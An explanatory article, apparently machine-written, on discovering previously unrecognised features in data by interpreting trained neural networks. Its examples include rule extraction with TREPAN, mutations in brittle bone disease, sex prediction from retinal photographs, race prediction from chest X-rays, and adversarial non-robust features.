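# Discovering unrecognised features in data by reading trained neural networks

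## Reading a trained network to find what matters in the data

A neural network is a computer model that learns to predict something from examples. For example, a network trained on thousands of X-rays that doctors have labelled healthy or diseased can label new ones. Nobody has to specify which properties of the images it should use, so it may rely on a pattern that radiologists never connected with the disease. If researchers can work out what the pattern is and describe it in terms other people understand, they have a new hypothesis about the disease that they can test.

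Finding what matters in the data by reading a trained network is hard for two reasons. The network stores what it has learned in a mass of numbers that no one can read directly, and a pattern that helps it predict may be an accident of its training data. Researchers were already working on the first problem in the 1980s, when networks were small enough to print on a page.

### How a network learns

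*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the method most neural networks still learn by. One of its demonstrations is simple enough to follow by hand. The network receives a row of six values, each 0 or 1, and has to report whether the row is symmetrical (reads the same from both ends). Eight of the 64 possible rows are symmetrical. The data is labelled, meaning that every row comes with the right answer.

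Six input units hold the row and one output unit gives the answer. Between them sit two hidden units, whose values the task does not specify. Each hidden or output unit multiplies every value it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and adds a fixed number of its own, the bias:

total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

It then maps the total to a value between 0 and 1 with the function 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). The output is close to 1 (on) when the total is large and positive, and close to 0 (off) when it is large and negative.

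Training starts from small random weights. The program runs all 64 rows through the network and adds up the squared differences between the outputs and the right answers. For each weight, it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the total error, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The calculation runs from the output layer back towards the inputs, hence the name back-propagation. After 1,425 sweeps through the rows, the network could detect symmetry.

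By then the weights from the six inputs to one hidden unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. The other hidden unit had almost the same weights with the signs reversed. In the symmetrical row 1 0 0 0 0 1, the first unit receives 14.2 − 14.2 = 0, so its negative bias keeps it off. The other unit stays off for the same reason, and the output unit's positive bias then turns it on. In the row 1 0 0 0 0 0, nothing cancels the 14.2, so one hidden unit comes on and suppresses the output. The sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which gives every possible half-row a different total, so only mirror-image halves cancel.

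The values of the hidden units for a given row are the network's *representation* of that row. Here the representation is a pair of numbers that encodes whether the row's two halves differ but loses most of the row's detail. That mismatch is a *learned feature*, a pattern that the network came to encode during training.

All six inputs matter equally, since changing any one value in a symmetrical row destroys the symmetry. But the outer two have weights four times as large as those of the second and fifth, so someone judging by the weights alone could wrongly conclude that the outer two matter most. No single weight shows the relation between inputs that makes a row symmetrical, and no input is evidence by itself. The first value, for example, is 1 in half of the symmetrical rows and in half of the others.

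Larger networks are even harder to interpret. Craven's 1996 doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gave several reasons. A typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands of weights and biases. The effect of one input often depended on the values of others, which could even reverse it. A feature that means something to people may be spread across many hidden units, while each hidden unit takes part in many features.

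### Readings and fidelity

A *reading* is a description of what a network has learned, in a form people can follow. It may be a rule, a formula, a named concept or a set of examples. Craven's thesis includes a tiny network that has an exact reading. Five true-or-false inputs feed a single output, with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, and the output is on when the total exceeds zero. Three rules reproduce this behaviour completely. The output is on if inputs 1, 2 and 3 are true, if 1 and 2 are true and 5 is false, or if 1 and 3 are true and 5 is false. Input 4 appears in none of the rules because its weight is zero.

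Exact readings soon grow too long to be useful, so researchers usually accept a shorter reading that is sometimes wrong about the network. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) defines a reading's *fidelity* as the percentage of test examples on which it gives the same answer as the network. In the five-input case, the single rule "on if 1 and 2 are true" agrees with the network for 28 of the 32 possible inputs, a fidelity of 87.5%.

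Accuracy measures how often an answer is right about the world. It is separate from fidelity, because a reading can be perfectly faithful to a network that has learned something false.

### The statement of 1995

The same paper, which Craven wrote with his thesis supervisor Jude Shavlik, gives an early and clear statement of the idea behind this line of work. They wrote that a learning system can pick out "salient features" in its data "whose importance was not previously recognized", and that people can review what it has found if they can understand the representations it forms. An *input feature* is any property of the data that the network receives, either a variable someone supplied, such as a patient's cholesterol level, or a pattern in raw data such as pixels or DNA letters. A *salient feature* is an input feature that matters for predicting the outcome under study.

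Craven and Shavlik offered this as a reason for wanting readable models but did not test it. Their experiments used voting records from the US Congress, a set of heart-disease cases and two collections of DNA sequences. They scored their readings on accuracy, fidelity and size, using size as a proxy for comprehensibility, which they considered hard to measure. Their criteria did not include whether a reading contained anything new to a cardiologist or a political scientist.

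Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree, a readable flow chart of simple tests, by querying a trained network. Programs can also learn such trees directly from data, but Craven and Shavlik argued that networks predict new cases better on many problems. On the heart-disease data, networks got 84.5% of test cases right, compared with 71.0% and 74.6% for two standard tree-learning programs, and networks were also more accurate on the other three data sets. Where a readable model predicts just as well, this argument no longer applies, and a researcher can read that model instead.

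A year later, Craven's thesis repeated the statement about salient features almost word for word under discovery, the second of its five reasons for wanting comprehensible models. The first reason is validation, because people want to know how a system reaches its decisions before they trust it, above all in fields like medical diagnosis. The third is explanation, which means accounting for a single decision and does not require a description of the whole model. The fourth is that someone who understands a model may see a better way to encode its inputs and so improve its accuracy. The fifth is refinement, which applies to programs that begin with an incomplete theory written by people and correct it during learning, since those people need to be able to read the corrections.

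The goals of validation and discovery can conflict when a network yields a surprising rule. If a rule taken from a diagnostic network surprised every cardiologist who read it, someone validating the network would suspect a fault, while someone hoping for a discovery would be delighted. Only evidence from outside the network can settle who is right.

### Earlier work on readable results and hidden units

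The demand that machine learning produce results people can read goes back at least to Michalski's *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* (1983). Its "comprehensibility postulate", which Craven's thesis quotes in full, holds that the results of computer induction should be symbolic descriptions resembling those a human expert might produce from the same material, with components "directly interpretable in natural language". This standard is a little odd for discovery. A description in an expert's style can have new content, but there may be no such description of a pattern that no expert could have noticed.

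Michalski was writing about symbolic methods. Researchers who trained networks approached the question by examining what the hidden units had learned to represent. The best-known example is Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), which used two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with identical structures. Together the trees yield 104 facts of the form "Colin, aunt, Jennifer". The network received the first person and the relationship and had to produce the second person. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate which people were similar in age or belonged to the same family.

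Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts and then examined the six hidden units that receive the input for the first person. One separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded the person's generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate value, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had supplied generation as a variable, but the network learned it because it made the regularities in the facts easier to express. Hinton compared this to chemists having to group very different-looking substances into acids, salts and bases before they could state laws about them.

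Hinton's test of whether the network had learned the structure was small. He trained it twice, each time testing it on the four remaining facts, and it got all four right in one run and three in the other. But simple correlation between inputs and outputs would have done badly, because the first person in each test fact had never appeared with the correct answer during training.

No unit encoded a person's sex, which at first surprised Hinton. This is probably because each relationship word already fixes the sex of the second person (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the first adds nothing. A property can be important in the world and still be missing from a network's representation because the task does not require it or another input already supplies it.

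Hinton also had an advantage that a scientist with unfamiliar data lacks. Having drawn the trees, Hinton knew that people have generations and branches, and could recognise both in the weights. Gorman and Sejnowski (1988), in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*, took the same kind of analysis to sonar, where the relevant features are not written into the problem by its designer. By August 1989 the subject had reached the computing magazine *BYTE*, in an article by Touretzky and Pomerleau (1989), in *What's hidden in the hidden units?*

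### The search for lethal features in brittle bone disease

Craven's thesis cites a 1993 study by Lawrence Hunter and Teri Klein as an example of discovery. They studied osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease, which results from mutations in the two genes for type I collagen, a protein that gives bone much of its strength. Some of the mutations kill before or shortly after birth, and others cause hardly any symptoms. *Structural Studies of Collagen and the Design of Collagen-based Biomaterials* (Klein, 1998) reports that researchers had by then recorded more than 150 point mutations, about half of them lethal. The puzzle was that the same change, such as replacing the amino acid glycine with serine, could be lethal at one position in the protein and survivable at another.

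Klein and Wong (1992), in *Neural networks applied to the collagenous disease Osteogenesis imperfecta*, had already tried using a neural network to distinguish lethal from non-lethal forms of the disease. Hunter and Klein then combined machine learning with statistical analysis to select the features of a mutation that were likely to be relevant from a large set of candidates. Their paper is listed as "Finding Relevant Biomolecular Features" in the conference programme from AAAI (1993), a scientific society for artificial intelligence. Another title on the programme is "Selecting Salient Features from Large Candidate Pools", so the vocabulary of 1995 was already in use in 1993.

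The study is a forerunner of the 1995 idea but does not prove it. It produced a list of likely features, and five years later Klein still called the relationship between a mutation's features and its lethality obscure. Hewett, Leuchner and colleagues later used a program that learns rules directly to predict the form of the disease, with an average accuracy of about 81.2% (*Analysis of mutations in the COLIA1 gene with second-order rule induction*, 2003).

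More recent clinical data support one candidate. In the 2019 study *Genotype–phenotype correlation study in 364 osteogenesis imperfecta Italian patients*, lethal outcomes were more common when a charged or branched amino acid replaced glycine (30.8%) than when a small or neutral one did (8.1%). The link held for only one of the two genes when each was analysed separately. Five glycine substitutions were lethal in some patients and not in others, which limits how well any model could predict lethality from the mutation alone.

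Slides by Larson (2026), in *The Role of AI and ML in Precision Medicine*, give accuracies from 2025 for six kinds of model that predict lethality. A decision tree scored 0.94 and a neural network 0.85. If those figures hold up, the case for reading a network is weak on this problem, because the decision tree is more accurate and people can read it directly.

But accuracy can make a model look better than it is when one outcome is rare. Only 24 of the 364 Italian patients had the lethal form, so a model that always predicted "not lethal" would be right for 93.4% of them but useless. Researchers therefore often report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case, here a lethal one, than to a random negative one. If a model scores three lethal cases at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two survivable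 ones at 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. A model that always gives the same answer also gets 0.5, however rare the deaths are.

### What "previously unrecognised" can mean

Craven and Shavlik wrote of features whose *importance* had gone unrecognised. People may or may not have known of the feature itself, and this makes a large difference to the work involved.

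Often the property is already known, and the discovery is that it is related to the outcome. Biochemists know which amino acids carry a charge, for example, but they may not know whether charge helps determine if a collagen mutation is lethal. For questions like this, a ranked list of variables is a usable reading of the network. Researchers can check it with ordinary statistics and search the literature to see whether the relationship has already been reported. Hunter and Klein's study is of this kind, as are Craven and Shavlik's decision trees, whose tests all use variables that people had supplied.

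In other cases the pattern has no name. If Hinton's families had belonged to a culture without a word for generation, the hidden unit would still have sorted people into three groups, and an observer could have listed the members of each, noticed what they shared and coined a term. Hinton suggested describing a unit by the set of people for whom it is active, which avoids the question of whether the network understands what "old" means. An unnamed pattern may not be new to everyone, since experienced clinicians sometimes respond to a look in a scan that they have never put into words. Identifying such a cue by reading a network is valuable because clinicians can then teach it, but it is a smaller discovery than finding a pattern no one had noticed.

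People cannot perceive some patterns even tacitly. A slight shift in brightness across thousands of pixels, or in the frequency of short strings across a genome, might predict an outcome that experts can only guess at. If viewers see no difference between examples placed side by side, researchers have to exaggerate the pattern until it becomes visible or turn it into a quantity that an instrument can measure. To support the claim that people cannot perceive the pattern, researchers also need to test people on the task and find that they perform at chance, because experts may use a cue without mentioning it.

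### The order of work

A search for unrecognised features in a trained network involves five jobs, roughly in this order:

1. Show that there is something to find, for instance that the network predicts better than experts or known variables can.
2. Extract a reading. Researchers may rewrite the network as rules, score how much each input contributes, generate altered inputs, or use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the representation into features people may be able to name.
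3. Ask experts to interpret the reading, name the feature and judge whether it is new.
4. Check that the reading describes what the network does.
5. Check the feature against the world, with fresh data and, where possible, an experiment.

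## Testing whether the network uses something people have missed

A network can predict an outcome very well without finding anything new. If it estimates the risk of a heart attack from a photograph by detecting signs of age, a doctor who knows the patient's date of birth already has that information. Before extracting a reading, researchers therefore measure the *surplus*, which is how much the network improves on predictions made from everything already known.

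### The surplus test

Using cases that the network did not see in training, researchers fit a model that predicts the outcome from all the known features, then add the network's score as another variable and fit the model again. For an outcome measured on a scale, they compare the share of variance explained, which is 0% for a model that always predicts the average and 100% for a perfect one. For a yes-or-no outcome, they compare the AUROC. They compare the two models on further cases, because an extra variable almost always improves the fit to the data used for fitting. The first model also has to allow for combinations of known features. Otherwise, an effect that depends on two known features together would be mistaken for something new found by the network.

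Experts may know things that the recorded variables don't capture, so researchers also ask them to predict the outcome for the same cases and add those predictions to the model. Economists included controls like this when they trained a network to predict judges' decisions from mug shots.

In an invented example, a network predicts people's lung capacity from chest scans. The only known influence is how much they have smoked, which a questionnaire records. Their answers explain 25% of the variance. Adding radiologists' guesses from the same scans raises this to 30%, and adding the network's score raises it to 42%. The extra 12 percentage points look like evidence of an undiscovered sign in the lungs.

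But the same numbers can arise when the network has detected nothing except smoking. Suppose that smoking really accounts for half of the variance and that people remember their smoking badly. The questionnaire, the guesses and the network's score are then three noisy measures of true smoking. If their errors are independent, the share of variance they explain together is

½ × P / (1 + P)

where P is the sum of their precisions. A measure's precision is the variance of true smoking divided by the variance of the measure's error. The questionnaire has a precision of 1, which gives ½ × ½ = 25%. The radiologists' guesses have a precision of 0.5, so P rises to 1.5 and the share to 30%. The network's score has a precision of 4, which brings P to 5.5 and the share to 42%. The surplus is false, because the scan is simply a better record of smoking than people's memories are. With an exact smoking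 history, the known feature would explain the full 50% and the network's score would add nothing. Researchers therefore need to measure the known features as well as they can before they claim a surplus.

### Predicting sex from photographs of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on such photographs from 284,335 patients. The patients came from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and EyePACS, a US screening service for diabetic eye disease. The networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 on another 12,026 patients from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*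 (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task.

A network can make a surprising prediction without using anything people have missed. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict from retinal photographs who would have a major cardiovascular event within five years. Its AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard European risk calculator and 0.66 for age alone. The test set contained only 150 events, so these figures are uncertain, but they provide no evidence that the network found a risk factor missing from the calculator.

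For sex, the study's only baseline was guessing. Yamashita and colleagues later supplied a stronger one by measuring about 40 properties of retinal photographs, including the paths of the blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that combining these properties gave an AUROC of 0.78 in young adults. Women had a more oval disc, for example, and their photographs were stronger in green and blue. The network's 0.97 is much higher, but the two figures come from photographs of different people, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much the network gains beyond the measured properties.

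Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had replicated the original result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues came close in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), with an AUROC of 0.93 on UK Biobank images. Their network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere, according to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. Part of what the network learned may therefore be specific to UK Biobank.

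Yamashita's group chose its measurements from clinical knowledge, so a network may use different ones. An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), started from a network instead. The researchers developed the network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, then listed possible sex differences by examining which regions influenced its answers. They screened the list on 100 new photographs and tested the remaining differences on another 400, which protects against differences that appear by chance when researchers try many measurements. In men, the area around the optic disc was darker and the blood vessels had more branches.

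These effects were small. The largest, in the number of junctions in the vessel network, was 0.30 standard deviations. If the counts follow a normal distribution, that measurement alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.58. The group's network reached 0.73, and Poplin's, trained on more than 500 times as many images, reached 0.97. The named differences may be part of what the networks use, but they leave most of the prediction unexplained. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features responsible as "elusive".

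### Predicting recorded race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tested known features more thoroughly. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White) from chest X-rays, using three collections of more than 220,000 images each. They treated race as a social category, not genetic ancestry. The AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, even when the test images came from a different collection than the training images.

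Gichoya and colleagues then tried to predict race without the images. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Three kinds of model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.64 or 0.65, against more than 0.95 for networks that received the X-rays. They compared these scores but did not add the network's score to the known features, though the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. Some doubt remains about the role of disease, because a network trained on data with equal disease distributions reached an AUROC of only 0.75. Balancing a data set usually means discarding cases, which could also have lowered the score.

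To find the cue, they altered the X-rays and measured what happened to the predictions:

- They clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density. The AUROC for Black patients was still 0.96 in one collection and 0.95 in another.
- They filtered out fine detail, which did serious damage only once the images were badly degraded. Filtering out the broad shapes left performance high even when radiologists could not tell that the picture was an X-ray.
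- Blurring lowered the AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.72, and adding noise lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.80.
- They cropped the images to one ninth of their area, and in most cases the network did almost as well as with the whole image.
- They covered the regions that seemed to influence the network most. The AUROC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

No single region or level of detail carried the cue, and Gichoya and colleagues could not identify it. Later work showed that the cue need not involve anatomy. Networks can predict race from just the number of pixels of each shade of grey, as Sutariya and Petersen (2026) note in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*.

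The brightness and framing of an X-ray depend partly on how staff take it. Gichoya and colleagues had argued that in two of their collections the hospitals imaged everyone in the same places and in the same way, presumably without regard to race. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that acquisition settings do affect the networks' predictions of race. One such setting is the view, because a frontal X-ray taken from behind a standing patient looks different from one taken from in front of a patient lying in bed. If hospitals image one group at the bedside more often, the view is evidence of race even though it is not a property of anyone's body. Correcting for such settings also made diagnostic networks miss disease less often in underserved groups.

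Lotter's finding explains part of the surplus, but it is hard to say how much remains. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal X-rays and one image per patient, and got an AUROC for race of just 0.64. But they had trained their network to diagnose disease, then frozen it and fitted a *probe*, a small model that tries to recover a known property from a network's representation. Their figure therefore measures how much information about race a diagnostic network retains, which may be much less than the X-rays contain. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, also used frontal images and probes, and distinguished Black from White patients with an average AUROC of 0.83 across six general-purpose image models.

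Kim and colleagues also tested whether the information mattered for diagnosis. They removed the part of each representation that a linear model could use to predict race, and the average AUROC for ten X-ray findings fell by only 0.0015. Doing the same for heart failure lowered it by 0.018. A representation can contain a pattern that hardly affects the prediction under study, so recovering a property with a probe does not show that the property explains a surplus.

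Gichoya and colleagues described a widespread belief in the profession that radiologists cannot detect the cue. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) directly compared models with board-certified radiologists and found that the models captured patients' demographic characteristics better.

### What can explain a surplus

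If known features are well measured and a surplus remains, the network may be using a feature that people can name once someone points it out. The darker area around the optic disc in men is a modest example. Researchers can measure such a feature directly, add it to the known features and repeat the test. The addition explains the surplus if the surplus disappears, but if it only shrinks, as the small retinal effects suggest it would when the network predicts sex, the set of known features is still incomplete.

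Another possibility is a *confounder*, something related to both the feature and the outcome that makes them appear connected. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) examined a network that predicts low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye, and found that eye makeup affected its predictions. A likely confounder is sex, because women wear makeup more often and are also more likely to have low haemoglobin. Medical images contain many other features that networks can use as shortcuts, including traces of the equipment that took them.

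Matching cases can rule out only the confounders that researchers have thought of and recorded. In their 2025 study of diabetic eye disease, Delavari and colleagues selected photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. Their network still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.75, so differences in those four variables are unlikely to explain its success.

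The network may also rely on a pattern that predicts the outcome but that people cannot perceive. Evidence that such patterns exist comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. For example, faint changes to a photograph of a dog can make a network label it a cat, although people still see the same dog. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the changes exploit real regularities in the data, not a defect of the networks as researchers had first thought. The paper called these regularities non-robust features because tiny alterations can reverse them.

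"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers made faint changes to photographs until a trained network gave each one a chosen wrong label. They then trained a second network on the altered photographs with those wrong labels, so that it learned from pictures of dogs marked "cat". The second network still often labelled ordinary photographs correctly, including those of real cats. It could not have learned this from the visible shapes in its training set, so the faint changes must have carried information that also occurs in unaltered photographs of cats. In a further experiment, the researchers made a training set without non-robust features, the useful patterns that such faint changes can disrupt. Networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images, which suggests that part of a normal network's accuracy depends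 on patterns people do not see.

Critics replied that the second network may have copied the first, since the first network's responses determined the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that information passed between the networks, but said that only non-robust features could have carried it. The debate has continued, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to networks packing more features into a representation than it has units.

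Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that non-robust features are useful for prediction but warns that their usefulness does not show what they are. Some may be patterns in the world that human senses miss. Others may be artefacts, regular by-products of the way a network processes its input. For example, the pitch of a train's horn drops as the train passes, although the horn does not change. The drop would mislead a listener who did not know its cause, but it can be used to calculate the train's speed once the cause is known. Buckner also cites experiments in which people guessed, at well above chance, the labels that networks would give to adversarial images. People may therefore be able to see some of a seemingly imperceptible pattern when asked the right question.

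Researchers can check for artefacts by training networks of different designs on the same data and seeing whether the same feature keeps appearing. Gichoya and colleagues used three designs for one collection of chest X-rays, and all three predicted race about equally well. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one design, but a confounder could still explain it, because every network received the same X-rays, including any traces of how staff had taken them.

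## Rewriting a network as rules, trees or known variables

When known features do not explain a network's success, researchers can build a *surrogate*, a simpler, readable model that imitates the network, to find out what the network uses. They train it much like any other model, but on the network's outputs instead of real-world answers. If the surrogate is small and has high fidelity, meaning that its outputs closely match the network's, people can study it in place of the network.

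*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on surrogates made of rules, the earliest from 1988. Some of the methods use only the network's outputs. Others translate the hidden units into rules one at a time and then combine the rules. Most of the methods suit only shallow networks, which have few layers. TREPAN, the tree-building algorithm from Craven and Shavlik's 1995 paper, uses only the outputs, so it works on a network of any design.

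### How TREPAN grows a tree

Each path through a decision tree ends in a leaf, which gives the answer. Programs that learn trees directly from data soon run short of cases, because every test divides them between two branches. After five even splits, 303 patients are reduced to nine or ten per branch, and the program has to choose its next test using only those. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating new cases and using the network to label them, which is why Craven and Shavlik call the network an oracle.

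TREPAN first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's predictions, right or wrong. It then generates cases until it has at least 1,000, picking each variable's value at random according to how often that value occurs in the training data. It finds the test that best separates the cases by the network's prediction, divides them into two branches and repeats this further down the tree. Cases generated for a branch must satisfy all the tests above it. In a branch for women over 60, for example, TREPAN fixes the sex, draws an age above 60 and leaves the other variables free.

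Picking each value separately ignores the relations between variables and can produce cases that never occur, such as a toddler who weighs 90 kilograms. The network's answer for such a case is irrelevant, but the tree has to fit it anyway. In his thesis, Craven reduced the problem by recounting the frequencies within a branch when its cases differed enough from those higher up the tree. He listed more realistic models of the data as future work.

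TREPAN always extends the leaf with the most room for improvement, which it scores as

reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those cases where the leaf gives the same answer as the network. A leaf reached by 40% of cases with 95% fidelity scores 0.4 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.02. A leaf reached by only 10% of cases with 70% fidelity scores 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.03, so TREPAN extends it first.

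TREPAN finishes a leaf once the sampled cases show, with 95% confidence, that the network gives the same answer for at least 95% of the cases that could reach that leaf. This takes 52 cases in a row with the same answer, according to the formula in Craven's thesis. The user also sets a maximum size for the tree, which was 15 tests in the 1995 experiments.

### Working out a 2-of-3 split

TREPAN's tests have the form *m-of-n*, meaning that at least m of n listed conditions must hold. Doctors use rules like this when they diagnose a disorder from any two of three symptoms.

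The five-input network from Craven's thesis, described earlier, shows how much space such tests can save. All three of its rules require input 1, so suppose the tree tests that first. When input 1 is true, the output is on if inputs 2 and 3 are both true, or if either is true and input 5 is false. That covers four of the eight possible combinations of inputs 2, 3 and 5.

To choose the next test, the version of TREPAN in the thesis measures how far each candidate reduces the uncertainty about the network's answer. If the output is on for a share p of the cases, the uncertainty in bits is

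−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 when the cases are evenly divided, as they are here, and 0 when they all have the same answer. The search adds one condition at a time, and either keeps m the same or raises it by one:

- "Input 2 is true" puts four combinations in each branch. The output is on for three of the four in one branch and one of the four in the other. The remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits, a gain of 0.19. "Input 3 is true" and "input 5 is false" do equally well.
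- With a second condition, the test becomes either "at least one of inputs 2 and 3 is true" or "both are true". Each has a gain of 0.31.
- Adding "input 5 is false" to either of these and requiring two of the three conditions separates the cases perfectly, for a gain of 1.

The tree now has two tests and a fidelity of 100%. If each test could use only one variable, the 2-of-3 split alone would require five tests.

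### Results on four data sets

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which learn trees directly from the data. C4.5 uses one variable per test, while ID2-of-3 uses m-of-n tests. The four tasks were diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene), recognising DNA that codes for protein, and identifying the party of members of Congress from their votes. Accuracy and fidelity are percentages of test cases.

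| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 92.2 |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8 | 87.6 | 91.4 | 90.8 |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0 | 84.4 | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| ID2-of-3 accuracy | 74.6 | 83.5 | 90.9 | 87.8 |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1 | 85.7 | 92.4 | 95.9 |
| Tests in TREPAN tree | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Conditions in those tests | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |
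| Tests in C4.5 tree | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Tests in ID2-of-3 tree | 15.7 | 12.6 | 66.0 | 19.2 |

TREPAN's trees were up to three percentage points less accurate than the networks but more accurate than both kinds of tree learned directly from the data. On promoters, the advantage over those trees was small enough to be due to chance. ID2-of-3 uses the same form of test as TREPAN, so the form alone does not explain TREPAN's better results, and learning from the network probably helped.

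Fidelity was lowest on promoters, at 85.7%, so the tree and the network disagreed about one sequence in seven. Each sequence either is a promoter or is not, which means that exactly one of the two was right whenever they disagreed. Because the network was 3.0 points more accurate overall, it must have been right and the tree wrong for about 8.7% of the sequences, and the reverse for about 5.7%. Nearly a tenth of the network's correct answers therefore depended on something that the tree does not describe. If the network had learned a pattern that was new to biologists, the tree could easily have missed it.

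A larger tree describes more of the network, but readers have more to study. In Craven's thesis, a later version of TREPAN raised fidelity on promoters by 3.4 points, to 89.1%, but increased the average number of conditions in its trees from 23.8 to 105.5.

### Reading rules from the weights

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, took rules from inside the network. A program first builds the network from rules in the scientific literature. It turns each rule into a unit, with large weights on connections to the rule's conditions and small weights on added connections to other inputs. It then trains the network on examples. The hidden units therefore have names from the start, such as "minus 10", named after one of the two sites in a promoter where a protein attaches to the DNA.

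Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* works through an example with a single unit that turns on when its weighted total exceeds 10.9. The unit has seven incoming connections, three with weights of about 6.1 and four with weights of about 1.1. The method first groups similar weights and replaces each with the group's average. It then removes any group that can never affect the result. The four light connections are such a group, because they add at most 4.4 to the total. With one heavy connection they reach only 10.5, and two heavy connections reach 12.2 without them. After adjusting the biases to correct for these changes, the method writes the simplified unit as a rule: the unit is on if at least two of the three heavy inputs are true.

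On the promoter task, the extracted rules gave the same answer as the network for 99% of the training examples. On a second task, finding the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out, they did so for 93%. But when the network was wrong, the rules gave the same answer only 10% of the time on the promoter task and 31% on the second task. Towell and Shavlik thought that extraction removed accidental patterns the network had picked up from its training examples.

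The method assumes that every unit is close to fully on or fully off, and that training does not change what a unit represents. These assumptions do not hold for networks that start from random weights, so TREPAN applies much more widely.

One result from this work came close to a discovery. The original promoter rules required two attachment sites and a "conformation", meaning certain letters elsewhere in the sequence that were supposed to give the DNA helix the right twist. The rules extracted after training did not include conformation. Towell and Shavlik concluded that letters outside the two sites matter less than biologists had hypothesised, and presented this as evidence from machine learning about a biological theory.

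The evidence was weak. The data contained only 53 promoters, and the conformation rules required particular letters at particular positions, so they could fail even if the twist of the helix mattered. The 53 negative examples were random stretches of 57 letters from a single piece of virus DNA about 1,500 letters long, so they must have overlapped heavily, and the network could have learned quirks of that piece. The discovery also did not require a network, since EITHER, a program that revises rules directly, dropped conformation too.

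### Whether the trees showed experts anything new

The appendix to Craven's thesis prints trees for seven problems but includes no expert comments on them. The easiest parts to interpret were already known or have doubtful explanations.

The tree for protein-coding DNA has only two tests, but they contain 13 and 28 conditions. Each condition is the presence or absence of a codon, a three-letter DNA word. The first test requires at least 11 of its 13 conditions to hold. Three of the 13 are the absence of the stop codons TAG, TAA and TGA, which mark the end of a protein and which biologists had known about since the 1960s. Several others are the absence of codons already known to be rare in the genes of *E. coli*, the bacterium that supplied the data.

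The same 11-of-13 test obscures the biological importance of a stop codon. A stop codon in the middle of a stretch is normally enough to show that the whole stretch does not code for protein, but the test gives it no more weight than any other condition.

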